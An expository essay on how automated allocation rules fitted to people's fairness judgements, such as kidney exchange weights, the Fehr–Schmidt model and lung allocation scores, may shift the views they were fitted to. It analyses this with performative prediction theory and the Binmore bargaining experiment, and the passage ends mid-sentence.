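# How automated fair-allocation rules change what people consider fair

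## Fitted fairness rules and the people they are fitted to

An allocation agent is an automated system that decides who gets how much of a limited resource, such as money, school places, donor organs or paid work. Its designers can take its rule from law or moral theory. They can also ask people what they consider fair, or watch how people divide things, and estimate the rule's parameters from the data. A rule estimated this way is a fitted fairness rule.

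The people who supplied the data, or others like them, then live under the rule. They see what it gives them and their neighbours, and they get used to it or complain about it. After a year, their idea of a fair share may differ from the one the designers measured. A change in people caused by using a model of them is called a performative effect. Whether fitted fairness rules have such effects, and in which direction, matters to anyone who wants to justify a rule by citing the views it was fitted to.

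### Weights for kidney patients

A patient who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. A kidney exchange pools such pairs and looks for swaps in which each donor gives to another pair's patient. The search is too hard to do by hand, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms. In most exchanges a committee sets the algorithm's priorities, often ad hoc. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate such priorities from lay people's judgements.

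They first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. Eighty responses listed age as an attribute that ought to count, and ten listed it as one that ought not. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised the count. Health-related behaviour and general health came next, and the team dropped everything below them, including whether the patient had dependents.

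The three remaining attributes each had two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. Each person in a new group of 289 judged all 28 pairs, choosing which patient should get the one available kidney.

Freedman and colleagues turned the 8,092 choices into weights using the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking players from match results. Each profile i has a score p_i, and the probability that a respondent picks i over j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). The most popular profile, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, scores 1 by convention. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scores 0.236, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer scores 0.003.

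The algorithm then runs twice. The first run ignores the profiles and finds the largest possible number of transplants. The second run uses the weights only to break ties, picking the solution with the highest total score among those that reach that number.

The team tested the weights in 20 simulation runs, each covering five years. About 62 percent of pairs found a match with or without the weights. But with the weights, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one, and almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. Freedman and colleagues do not advocate using these weights in a real exchange, for which they would want doctors, patients and donors involved. Nobody has lived under this rule, so it is unknown whether the 289 respondents would have answered differently after a few years of it.

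### The Fehr–Schmidt model and the ultimatum game

For divisions of money, economists have a more general description of fairness views. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes and will pay to avoid them. For two people, i and j, with payoffs x_i and x_j, the utility of person i is

U_i = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

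The parameter α measures how much person i minds being behind, and β how much i minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β lies between 0 and 1, since a person with β = 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead. If someone with α = 0.5 gets 3 dollars and the other person gets 7, her utility is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, which is better than the 0 she would have if both got nothing. If she gets 2 and the other person gets 8, her utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so she would rather both got nothing.

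People face that choice in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share s of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; if she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knew this would offer next to nothing. But in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the money, and fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent. Responders often refused low offers.

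The model gives the smallest share that a responder will accept. Set the sum at 1. A responder who accepts a share s below one half ends up 1 − 2s behind the proposer, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to her. Rejecting is worth 0, because both then have nothing and neither is behind. She accepts if s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s(1 + 2α) ≥ α, and the smallest acceptable share is therefore

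s = α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 / 2, or 25 percent. The other parameter, β, doesn't affect it because an offer below one half never gives the responder more than the proposer. As α grows, the threshold rises towards one half without reaching it.

An α of 0.5 is close to the typical estimate. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean of 0.467, with a 95 percent interval from 0.302 to 0.642. In the formula, the mean gives a threshold of about 24 percent, and the ends of the interval give 19 and 28 percent. Individuals vary far more. In Fehr and Schmidt's own rough distribution, 30 percent of people accept any offer, 30 percent require at least a quarter of the total, 30 percent require at least a third, and 10 percent require at least four ninths.

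It seems safest to read α as a summary of how people behave in a certain kind of situation, from which one can infer something about their fairness views but not everything. According to the survey *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), the model fits behaviour well in several games, including the ultimatum game and games about paying for a public good. It does badly in the dictator game, where the recipient has no say. The model predicts that players will give either half or nothing, but in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60 percent gave something in between. They suggest fixing this with a curved utility function. People may also turn down an offer for different reasons. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) uses a model with a separate parameter for moral concern beside α and β. In the simpler model, a person who rejects on principle could look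 like one who hates being behind. Fehr and Charness (2023) report in their review, *Social Preferences*, that merit, luck and equality of opportunity also affect how people want to divide things, and the two-parameter formula has no term for any of them.

### From description to instruction

Fehr and Schmidt described how people behave, but their model can easily be turned into an instruction for an allocation agent. Suppose a company builds an agent that divides a bonus between a team leader and an assistant. Its analysts run ultimatum games with the staff, estimate α = 0.5, and calculate that a typical assistant accepts 25 percent but refuses anything less. Someone then sets the assistant's share to 25 percent in the agent's configuration.

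The arithmetic is the same before and after that line, but the line treats 25 percent as fair, which nobody in the games called it. In the model, the fair division is one half, and 25 percent is the point at which an assistant is barely willing to accept the unfairness. The instruction also gives everyone the share that suits the typical person. Under Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 40 percent of people would refuse a quarter, and even a wholly selfish proposer who knew the distribution would do better to offer a third.

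Freedman and colleagues saw the same difficulty in their kidney scores. Scores of 1 and 0.236 mean that respondents prefer the first kind of patient to the second about 81 percent of the time. Used as weights, these scores make one transplant for the first kind worth more than four for the second, which does not follow from the respondents' answers. This made little difference in their simulations, since evenly spaced weights in the same order produced nearly the same matches. But the weights were only used to break ties, and their sizes might matter more in a rule that used them for more than that.

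The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes US transplant policy, wanted to replace the hard boundaries between classes of patient in lung allocation with a composite score. UNOS, the non-profit organisation that ran the network, explains that the work had a descriptive part and a prescriptive part. In the descriptive part, analysts used thousands of past match runs to estimate which priorities were implicit in the existing policy. In the prescriptive part, the lung committee and the wider community compared attributes with one another to revisit those value judgements. OPTN (2020) reported on the community's exercise, which took place in August 2020. According to OPTN's meeting summary of October 2020, the committee noticed a large gap between the role of proximity in the existing policy and the priority that the comparisons gave to efficient placement of organs.

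By early 2021 the committee's comparisons had produced percentage weights: 31 percent for being a child, 29 for survival on the waiting list, 17 for biological factors that make a match difficult, 13 for survival after the transplant, 6 for placement efficiency and 4 for having once been a living donor. The committee did not treat these weights as final and could change them before they were used to allocate organs. It asked for modelling of four variants, one of which raised placement efficiency from 6 percent to 40 (OPTN, 2021).

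In their article on the score, Valapour and colleagues count it as an advantage that the weights can change with the lung transplant community's "contemporary and collective ethos". Updating the weights this way makes sense if the ethos develops independently of the score. But if doctors and patients have grown used to the score, a new round of comparisons will partly measure its effect on their views.

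A weight fitted to people's judgments about one resource may also be wrong for another. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, separate prescriptive work on fairness, which looks for the right definition, from the study of what people perceive as fair. They had 747 people choose between hypothetical recipients of various services. Respondents were more likely to choose old people than young people for palliative care but less likely to choose them for life-saving resources, so an age weight fitted to one would have the wrong sign for the other. Answers also differed between Democrats and Republicans, so the fit depends on whom the designers asked.

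### Judgement, expectation and norm

"Fairness views" covers several things that a rule can change separately. The assistant whose share has been 25 percent for a year may still say that a fair division is one half, which is her fairness judgement. She will also expect the agent to pay her 25 percent next month, and this prediction is one kind of fairness expectation. Another kind is her belief about what other people think ought to happen, for which she might give a different figure again.

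A fairness norm is a rule of division that people follow because they believe others follow it and think they should. The agent's rule has become a norm if the staff start to split tips 75 to 25 among themselves where no software makes them, because they believe that tips are and ought to be split this way.

Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether someone's view of what is fair has changed. Suppose the assistant now accepts 20 percent in an ultimatum game, though she refused it a year ago. She may have come to think it fair, or she may think it as unfair as ever and have stopped hoping for better. An analyst who refits Fehr and Schmidt's model will find a lower α in both cases. Fehr and Schmidt note that fairness judgements depend on a reference outcome, which comes from complicated social comparisons. They set it at an equal split because laboratory subjects arrive as equals and get their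 roles at random. Colleagues who have spent a year under a 75 to 25 rule may no longer compare themselves with an equal split. Because the formula keeps the reference point fixed, this change would look like a weaker dislike of inequality.

Surveys can separate judgement from prediction by asking for both. The wording of the judgement question seems to have a limited effect. Hannan and colleagues varied whether the question mentioned fairness and whether respondents were giving a service or taking it away, and found that these changes affected answers only in low-stakes settings.

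### Four things that can happen after deployment

Once a rule is in use, the views it was fitted to may move towards it, making the rule self-reinforcing. Hannan and colleagues describe one reason to expect this, system justification theory, which holds that people tend, often without noticing, to favour allocations that preserve the existing order. Hosseini (2024) also remarks in *The Fairness Fair* that fairness principles and outcomes often influence the preferences of the people concerned. A rule can even become the best fit to the views people hold while living under it, which makes it performatively stable, though people could agree with it only because they are used to it, without endorsing it on reflection.

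People's views may also move away from the rule that was fitted to them, which makes the rule self-defeating. A respondent who compares two kidney patients on a screen does not see that the combined choices will roughly halve some patients' chances relative to others. Seeing this effect in practice could change her mind. Automation itself may also provoke resistance. Hosseini cites experiments in which people found the results of group discussion fairer than those an algorithm prescribed.

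People's views of what is fair may also stay the same. Nearly everyone might fail to notice a rule that only breaks ties. People can adjust their predictions to a rule within days without changing their judgements of what is fair, so researchers who report "no change" need to specify what did not change.

Finally, views can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule. Two studies of kidney allocation provide good evidence of this, since neither had an allocation rule in use. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, participants departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 percent of the time. In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404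 people through at least three sessions and found rates between 6 and 20 percent, with higher rates for choices that involved more trade-offs. For the least consistent participants, a model trained on one session generally predicted later answers less accurately the more questions they had answered since.

Some of these reversals are noise from tiredness or inattention, and some may be people working out what they think. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on kidney allocation by the same research group, reports that two participants changed their minds about whether dependents should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons. It would therefore not be unusual for a designer to find that a tenth of the answers to hard cases had changed two weeks after launch. A shift of the whole population in one direction would be stronger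 evidence that views had changed, because random reversals partly cancel out.

### Stand-ins for a deployed agent

The ideal study would follow people before, during and after they routinely used a rule fitted to their own fairness views, and compare them with a group that never had the rule. Each available study supplies part of this. Binmore and colleagues (1993) had people bargain with programmed partners, so the experimenters controlled the "rule", but it was not fitted to the participants. Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006) imposed a minimum wage in a laboratory labour market and later removed it, which shows whether the effect outlasts the rule. Herz and Taubinsky (2018) used no rule. Their participants gained experience of a market and then judged or made offers, which isolates the effect of exposure to certain outcomes.

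Experiments in which people train or face an AI are closer in technology, but they mostly concern how people behave when they know a machine is learning from them. A redistribution rule learned from human votes is fully a fitted fairness rule, but it was tested in short laboratory games. Pricing and school-assignment algorithms, unlike the rules in these experiments, have been in public use for years. However, their designers generally did not fit them to anyone's fairness judgements, and people may object to the price or the school as much as to the principle.

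## A formal model of a rule that changes the views it was fitted to

When designers refit a fairness rule after a year of use, their new data come from people who have lived under the old version. Economic forecasting has a similar problem. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would change the economy and make the forecast wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that forecasters can in principle account for this effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, retell that reply for forecasts of a single number, and the same argument applies to a fairness rule.

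Let a rule give the weaker party r percent of some sum, and let R(r) be the percentage that people call fair once they live under that rule. Plotted for r from 0 to 100, R starts on or above the diagonal R(r) = r, since nobody can call less than 0 percent fair, and ends on or below it, since nobody can call more than 100 percent fair. If views respond to the rule without jumps, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there people call fair exactly what the rule gives. But there may be several such points, and the argument doesn't show how designers could reach one or whether it would be a good outcome.

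### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, extended the idea to machine learning, where a model can have many parameters. Write θ for the parameters and z for a data point, such as one person's answer to a fairness question. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model fits that answer. In ordinary training the answers come from a fixed distribution, and the designer picks the θ with the lowest average loss. In performative prediction the distribution depends on the model in use. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of answers that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The average loss of a model on the answers it brings about is its performative risk:

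PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here E stands for the average. The parameters appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the people who answer.

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the distribution it brings about, so retraining on that distribution returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the distribution that it brings about itself.

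Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable and an optimal model with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A visible feature X is +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and X = +1, the stable model gives heads a probability of 72.2 percent, which matches the true probability. The optimal model gives 75 percent, while the true probability is 72.5 percent. Its forecast is slightly off, but it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, so the average squared error falls from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

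### When repeated retraining converges

Retraining is the usual response when data change. Designers deploy a model, collect new data, fit the next model to them and deploy that. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation, and they prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε limits how strongly people react to the model. If two models differ by some amount, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. The difference between distributions is measured as the earth mover's distance, the smallest average shift in the answers that turns one distribution into the other. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as θ moves away from its best value, so a large γ means that the data determine the best model precisely. β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or the parameters change.

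Under this condition, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any of the three assumptions fails, retraining may never converge, although it can still do so in particular cases that violate the condition.

### Case A: anchored views

In this hypothetical example, before there is any rule, everyone says that the weaker party to a deal should get s0 = 40 percent. An allocation agent then gives the weaker party r = 50 percent, perhaps because its analysts surveyed the wrong department. The variable s is the share that people afterwards consider fair, not the share they expect the weaker party to get.

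In Case A something outside the rule, such as custom or a moral conviction, keeps pulling people back to 40. Their view is

s = s0 + a(r − s0)

where a gives the strength and direction of the rule's effect. With a = 0.3 the rule is self-reinforcing, and views move from 40 to 43. The designers retrain and set r = 43. Now the rule is only 3 points above the anchor, so people call 40.9 fair. The next round gives 40.27, and the rule returns to 40.

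With a = −1.2, the rule is self-defeating. People living under a rule of 50 react against it and call 28 fair. When the designers retrain the rule to 28, people find it much too low and call 54.4 fair. The swings grow until they reach 0, the lowest possible share, and the answers then alternate between 0 and 88.

Suppose the designers minimise the squared loss (s − r)², whose slope in r is 2(r − s). Moving r by one point changes the slope by 2, so γ = 2. Moving s by one point also changes it by 2, so β = 2 and γ/β = 1. Two rules that differ by one point lead to views that differ by |a| points, so ε = |a|, and the general condition becomes |a| < 1. The same result follows from the formula, because retraining sets the rule equal to the latest view, so each round multiplies the rule's distance from 40 by a.

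*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses an equation of this kind for traffic. If an app predicts an unusually quick trip, more drivers take the route and slow it down. The usual travel time is the anchor. The paper also distinguishes updating a model from deploying it. An update changes nobody's behaviour until it is deployed, so designers can choose how much to change the model before they deploy it.

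The designers can prevent the swings by moving only part of the way to the latest survey answer. Suppose a = −1.2 and they go halfway. From 50 they move to 39, people then say 41.2, and the next rule is 40.1. Small steps don't help if a is greater than 1, because people's answers are then further off than the rule, in the same direction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that beyond the γ/β threshold, gradual updating fails in some cases whatever the step size.

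Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a general version of Case A, in which the average outcome is a fixed signal plus a multiple of the model's own prediction. He shows that two retraining steps are enough to recover both the signal and the multiple. In the example with a = 0.3, the rule went from 50 to 43 to 40.9. Dividing the second change by the first gives a (−2.1/−7 = 0.3), and the anchor of 40 follows, so designers could skip the remaining rounds. If people's views also drift for other reasons, this ratio no longer isolates the rule's effect, and designers need methods for detecting performative drift, such as the one in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024).

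Hardt also shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge when it otherwise would not. Such a penalty is less attractive for a fairness rule than for a video recommender, because it stabilises the rule by pulling the weaker party's share towards zero. With a = −1.2 and a penalty of 0.5 times r², the rule settles at 32.6, while people living under it call 48.9 fair.

### Case B: views with memory

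In Case B there is no anchor. People start each round from the view they held in the last one and move some way towards the current rule or away from it:

s(t+1) = s(t) + a(r(t) − s(t))

The first step is the same as before. Views start at 40, the rule is 50, and a = 0.3, so people come to call 43 fair. The designers retrain and set r = 43. But this time nothing pulls people back to 40, so the rule and the views both stay at 43 permanently, and the remaining error is zero.

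If the designers leave the rule at 50, views keep approaching it and reach 48.3 after five rounds. With a = −0.3 they move away, to 37 after one round and 33.1 after two. Retraining stops the movement in either direction, so the permanent result depends on how long the rule of 50 was in force:

| Rounds under the rule of 50 before retraining | Permanent share if a = 0.3 | Permanent share if a = −0.3 |
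|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 37.0 |
| 2 | 45.1 | 33.1 |
| 3 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| 5 | 48.3 | 12.9 |

Retraining removes the effect of the original mistake in Case A when a = 0.3, but makes it permanent in Case B. In the right-hand column, a rule that was too generous to the weaker party leaves that party permanently worse off than before. A designer who sees only that views moved from 40 to 43 after one round can't tell which case applies.

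Case B falls outside the framework of Perdomo and colleagues. They assume that the distribution map stays fixed, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe this as assuming that people react to each model as if it were the first one deployed. In Case B, however, a rule of 50 produces views of 43 in its first round and 45.1 in its second.

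*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) drops this assumption. It replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the current distribution of data and the deployed model and returns the next distribution. A model and a distribution are then stable as a pair if the model is the best fit to the distribution and the distribution stays the same while the model is in use. In one of the paper's examples, a fraction δ of the data responds to the new model in each round and the rest carries over. If the people who respond adopt the rule's share as their own view, the average view follows Case B with a = δ.

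Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, also model people who adapt slowly, such as loan applicants who need months to build up a credit history. Memory can make retraining less reliable. Brown and colleagues construct a case with squared loss in which retraining diverges for ε between 0.5 and 1, although ε < 1 is enough for convergence in the framework without memory.

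Their theorem guarantees convergence to a unique stable pair if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits the response to previous views as well as to the model. For squared loss, this means ε < 1/2. Case B never meets this condition, because the next view gives weight 1 − a to the current view and a to the rule, and at least one of these weights is always at least 1/2 in absolute value. Case B also has a stable pair at every share from 0 to 100, so it lacks the unique pair that the theorem guarantees.

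Brown and colleagues also consider waiting until the population has settled before each retraining. With a = 0.3, this would be the worst way to get back to 40, because views would settle at 50 and retraining would produce the same rule again.

Real people may well have both a memory and an anchor. Suppose they move 30 percent of the way towards the rule in each round and also 10 percent of the way back to 40. After one round under the rule of 50, they say 43. If the designers now retrain every round, views return to 40, but the first step back is only 0.3 points, and halving the gap takes almost seven rounds. A survey taken soon after retraining would probably miss the return.

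### Sudden and strong reactions

People may also react abruptly to a rule. Suppose they call a share of 60 fair for the weaker party whenever it gets less than half, and 40 whenever it gets half or more. Retraining from 50 gives 40, then 60, then 40 again, and no single share is stable. Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff. For instance, schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set value, and actual graduation rates jump at that value.

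Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by having the designer choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data that the mixture produced. They prove that such mixtures can always be found, however people respond, even if the response depends on the whole history of deployed models. They use a no-regret algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. The stable mixture selects one of the algorithm's successive models at random, each with equal probability.

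A mixture of rules can be almost stable in this sense even if no one gets the share they call fair. In the example with the jump at one half, suppose an agent gives the weaker party 50 percent half the time and 49.99 percent the other half. People who get 50 call 40 fair, and people who get 49.99 call 60 fair. Their answers average 50, and no single share fits them noticeably better than the mixture does. The mixture is therefore almost exactly stable, while everyone is about 10 points away from the share they call fair. If the rules in a mixture differ more than these two do, people with the same claim will also get noticeably different shares by lottery, and some may object to that.

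Each deployed rule may change the people it is tried on, so the number of deployments also matters. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo find a stable mixture in roughly d × log(1/τ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and τ is the remaining loss that the designer tolerates. The no-regret method needs a number of deployments that grows as a power of 1/τ. They prove that when τ is small, no method can do much better than their new one in the worst case. They also show that if people react weakly and smoothly, with εβ/γ no greater than 1, the designer can get a single stable model by averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture.

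Just beyond that limit, a single stable model can be very hard to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the problem becomes PPAD-hard there, which means that no efficient general method is known for solving it. This affects rules with many parameters. If a rule sets a single share and people react to it smoothly, designers can narrow down the answer by trial, as long as the trials have no lasting effect on people's views.

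### What a good fit can hide

If a company in Case B surveys its staff after retraining, it will find that they consider 43 percent fair, which is also what its agent gives. The match would be just as perfect at 12.9 or 48.3 percent, so it isn't evidence that the rule is right. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is easy to certify because it requires only data collected under the rule in use. One refits the model to those data and checks whether the parameters stay the same. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there give no reason to doubt the model.

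Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can also be far from optimal. To certify that a model is optimal, a designer would need to know how people would respond to every alternative. Even that wouldn't be enough to choose a fairness rule, because "optimal" here means having the lowest loss, and in Case B every share that matches people's views has a loss of zero. To defend 40 over 43, the designer needs information from outside the fit, such as answers recorded before deployment, a comparison group or a moral argument.

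A rule can also pass a fairness test before deployment and fail it afterward. Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, discuss scores that predict who will stay unemployed for a long time. One common fairness criterion requires that, among people with the same score, the outcome doesn't depend on gender. But outcomes change once caseworkers use the scores to decide whom to help, and they cite a proof that a score meeting this criterion at training will almost certainly violate it after deployment. Their concern is jobs rather than opinions about fairness, but a designer who relies on a survey taken before launch has the same problem, since the respondents had not yet lived with the rule.

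### A reward for making people agree

So far everyone has held the same view. In a real population views vary, and the average squared loss of a rule r is then

PR(r) = (variance of views under r) + (average view under r − r)²

The variance affects the choice of rule only if it differs between rules. In that case, a designer who minimises performative risk has a reason to prefer rules under which people agree.

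In Case A with a = 0.3, suppose that views have a standard deviation of 10 points under a rule of 40 but only 5 under a rule of 50, perhaps because an even split is harder to argue with. Under the rule of 40, the average view is 40 and the risk is 100 + 0 = 100. Under the rule of 50, the average view is 43 and the risk is 25 + 49 = 74. The designer should choose 50 by this standard, although 40 matches the average view exactly and 50 misses it by 7 points.

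Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into learning, which means fitting the data as they are now, and steering, which means moving people to where they are easier to predict. A rule of 50 has a loss of 200 on the views found under the existing rule of 40, twice the existing rule's loss. Steering then lowers the loss by 126, which more than makes up for the worse fit. *Performative Power* (2022) describes the same incentive for firms, which can reduce their risk by steering customers towards more predictable behaviour. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that rewarding accurate forecasts could also push the world towards being more predictable, with possible harm to healthcare and other areas.

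More agreement could be good if people had discussed the rule and found it reasonable. But the variance also falls if critics give up complaining or leave the company before the next survey. The loss is the same in all these cases. Accuracy can be the wrong goal in other settings too. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) gives the example of school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate in order to help those students. If the help works, many of the predictions will be wrong, which is a good result. Designers could add other goals to the loss, but they would first have to decide which changes in people's views count as improvements.

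Ordinary retraining does not reward agreement in this way, because each new fit treats current views as fixed and fits the rule to their average. If views have an anchor, retraining would move the rule in the example from 50 to 43 and then towards 40, which makes it the safer procedure in that case. Without an anchor, the rule would stop at 43.

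## Programmed bargaining partners: Binmore and colleagues, 1993

In the formal model, a rule's effect on people's views is permanent if nothing outside the rule returns them to their earlier views. In a laboratory, experimenters can expose people to a way of dividing things, then remove it and see whether people keep to it. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues did this in *Focal Points and Bargaining* (1993) with 21 groups of 12 undergraduates at the University of Michigan. The students first bargained with computer-controlled opponents that all moved towards the same division, then with each other, and finally said what they thought would be fair.

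### The game and four ways to divide

The students played the Nash demand game, in which two players each claim an amount without knowing the other's claim. If there is enough for both claims, each player gets what she claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. The students claimed lottery tickets. After every ten games, each ticket a student had collected gave her a 1 percent chance of winning 10 dollars, so a ticket was worth about ten cents.

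Player I could get at most 10 tickets from a game and player II at most 5. Students switched between these roles and changed partners after every game, without knowing whom they were playing.

The team chose four divisions from bargaining theory, given here with player I's tickets first:

- The equal increments solution, (4.1, 4.1), gives both players the same gain over getting nothing. It is also the best possible division for whoever gets less, which is the standard associated with the philosopher John Rawls.
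- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, (6.8, 3.4), gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get, here 68 percent.
- The Nash bargaining solution, (8.4, 2.9), has the largest product of the two amounts.
- The utilitarian solution, (9.9, 2.1), has the largest sum, 12 tickets against 8.2 for the equal split.

In the plain version of the game, any of these divisions is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing only her own claim. For example, if player II is sure to claim 4.1, player I can do no better than claim 4.1 too, because a higher claim leaves both with nothing.

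Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, illustrate this with a thought experiment. A man plays many games against the experimenter's confederates, who always let him have 80 percent of the money. You then play him once, knowing his history, and each of you writes down a final demand. Asking for more than 20 percent would be risky, because he has every reason to expect 80 percent again. In their laboratory study, bargainers with different expectations received different payoffs.

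Binmore and colleagues changed the game by blurring the limit on what two players could claim together. If a pair of claims went slightly over the limit, the computer still accepted it with some probability, which fell to zero at 10 percent over, so players could now gamble on a slightly higher claim.

At the equal split, claiming more is a much better gamble for player I than for player II. From (4.1, 4.1) to (6.8, 3.4) along the limit, player I gains 2.7 tickets while player II loses only 0.7. An extra ticket claimed by player I therefore adds only about a quarter as much risk as one claimed by player II, and both have the same 4.1 tickets to lose. This gives player I a reason to claim more and player II a reason to accept less. At the utilitarian division, player II has the reason to claim more and player I to accept less, because player I has 9.9 tickets to lose and player II only 2.1.

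Students could change their claims in steps of 0.1 tickets. The resulting game has 12 exact equilibria, from (6.3, 3.6) to (9.3, 2.5), excluding those where both players ask for impossible amounts. Of the four divisions, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions lie within this range. The team hadn't expected this to matter, because they thought students would ignore gains of about a penny a game. Very close to each division, there were claims that neither player could improve on by more than that.

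### Robots first, then people

Each group began with ten practice games against opponents the students knew were robots. The robots started from a fixed set of claims and slowly converged on one of the four divisions. Yellow squares on the screen showed the latest claims of all potential opponents, and turned red as the student moved her own claim to an incompatible level. In 16 of the groups, another marker showed how many tickets a claim would earn on average if the others repeated their last claims. The students then played 40 games against each other, with the same kind of display.

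By the end of practice, the typical claims were close to the robots' division in every version. The students seem to have been looking for the most profitable claims rather than copying the robots. When the robots were near (4.1, 4.1), the most profitable claims against them were 4.6 as player I and 4.0 as player II. The students' median claims were on average 0.21 tickets away from these and 0.69 away from the equal split. The students had learned what to expect from the robots, and they could profit from that without thinking the robots' division fair.

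The table gives the averages of the groups' median claims, and of the median amounts they called fair after the last game. Games 11 and 12 were the first played against people.

| Robots' division | Number of groups | Games 11–12 | Games 49–50 | Called fair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal increments (4.1, 4.1) | 5 | 4.75, 3.82 | 6.67, 3.51 | 6.24, 3.53 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (6.8, 3.4) | 3 | 6.52, 3.32 | 7.62, 3.20 | 7.45, 3.20 |
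| Nash (8.4, 2.9) | 3 | 8.00, 2.98 | 8.32, 3.00 | 8.12, 3.02 |
| Utilitarian (9.9, 2.1) | 5 | 8.95, 2.33 | 8.54, 2.84 | 8.33, 2.73 |
| Equal increments, no earnings marker | 5 | 4.97, 3.85 | 7.28, 3.32 | 6.44, 3.45 |

The equal split did not last. With the two claims plotted as coordinates, the average of the group medians was 0.708 tickets from the equal split in the first games against people and 2.637 tickets from it at the end. The utilitarian division was even harder to establish, although the team had thought it might be particularly attractive. The distance from it was 0.160 at the end of practice, 0.977 in the first games between students, and 1.548 at the end. The groups that started near the Nash solution moved closer to it, from 0.409 to 0.130. Those that started near the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution drifted somewhat, from 0.295 to 0.841, but stayed among the equilibria.

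Small amounts of money were enough to bring this about. In the first games against people, at least one of the two players could typically have gained about half a ticket by changing her claim. That was worth five cents a game, or two dollars over the 40 games. By the last games, the possible gain had shrunk to about a third of a cent. These figures are for the median claims. In several groups, a tenth of the claims at the end were still at least half a ticket worse than the best available.

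Binmore and colleagues acknowledge that the earnings marker may have encouraged students to chase small gains, but they point out that groups without it behaved in much the same way. However, they tested groups without the marker only with the equal split, and those students could still see everyone's latest claims.

Some of the robots' influence remained. Among groups with the marker, those that had practised at the equal split ended with median claims for player I between 6.35 and 7.20, while those that had practised at the utilitarian division ended between 7.85 and 9.30. All of these groups had moved to or very close to the equilibria, but to different parts of the range. In the formal model's terms, groups outside the range were pulled back towards it, as in Case A. Inside the range there was little pull in any direction, so a group's history could have a lasting effect, as in Case B.

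### What the students called fair

After the last game, the computer asked, "What do you feel would be a fair amount for each player to get?" The students answered by moving a cursor for each player. Binmore and colleagues compared each group's median answer for player I with the median of its last claims as player I, and found this relationship:

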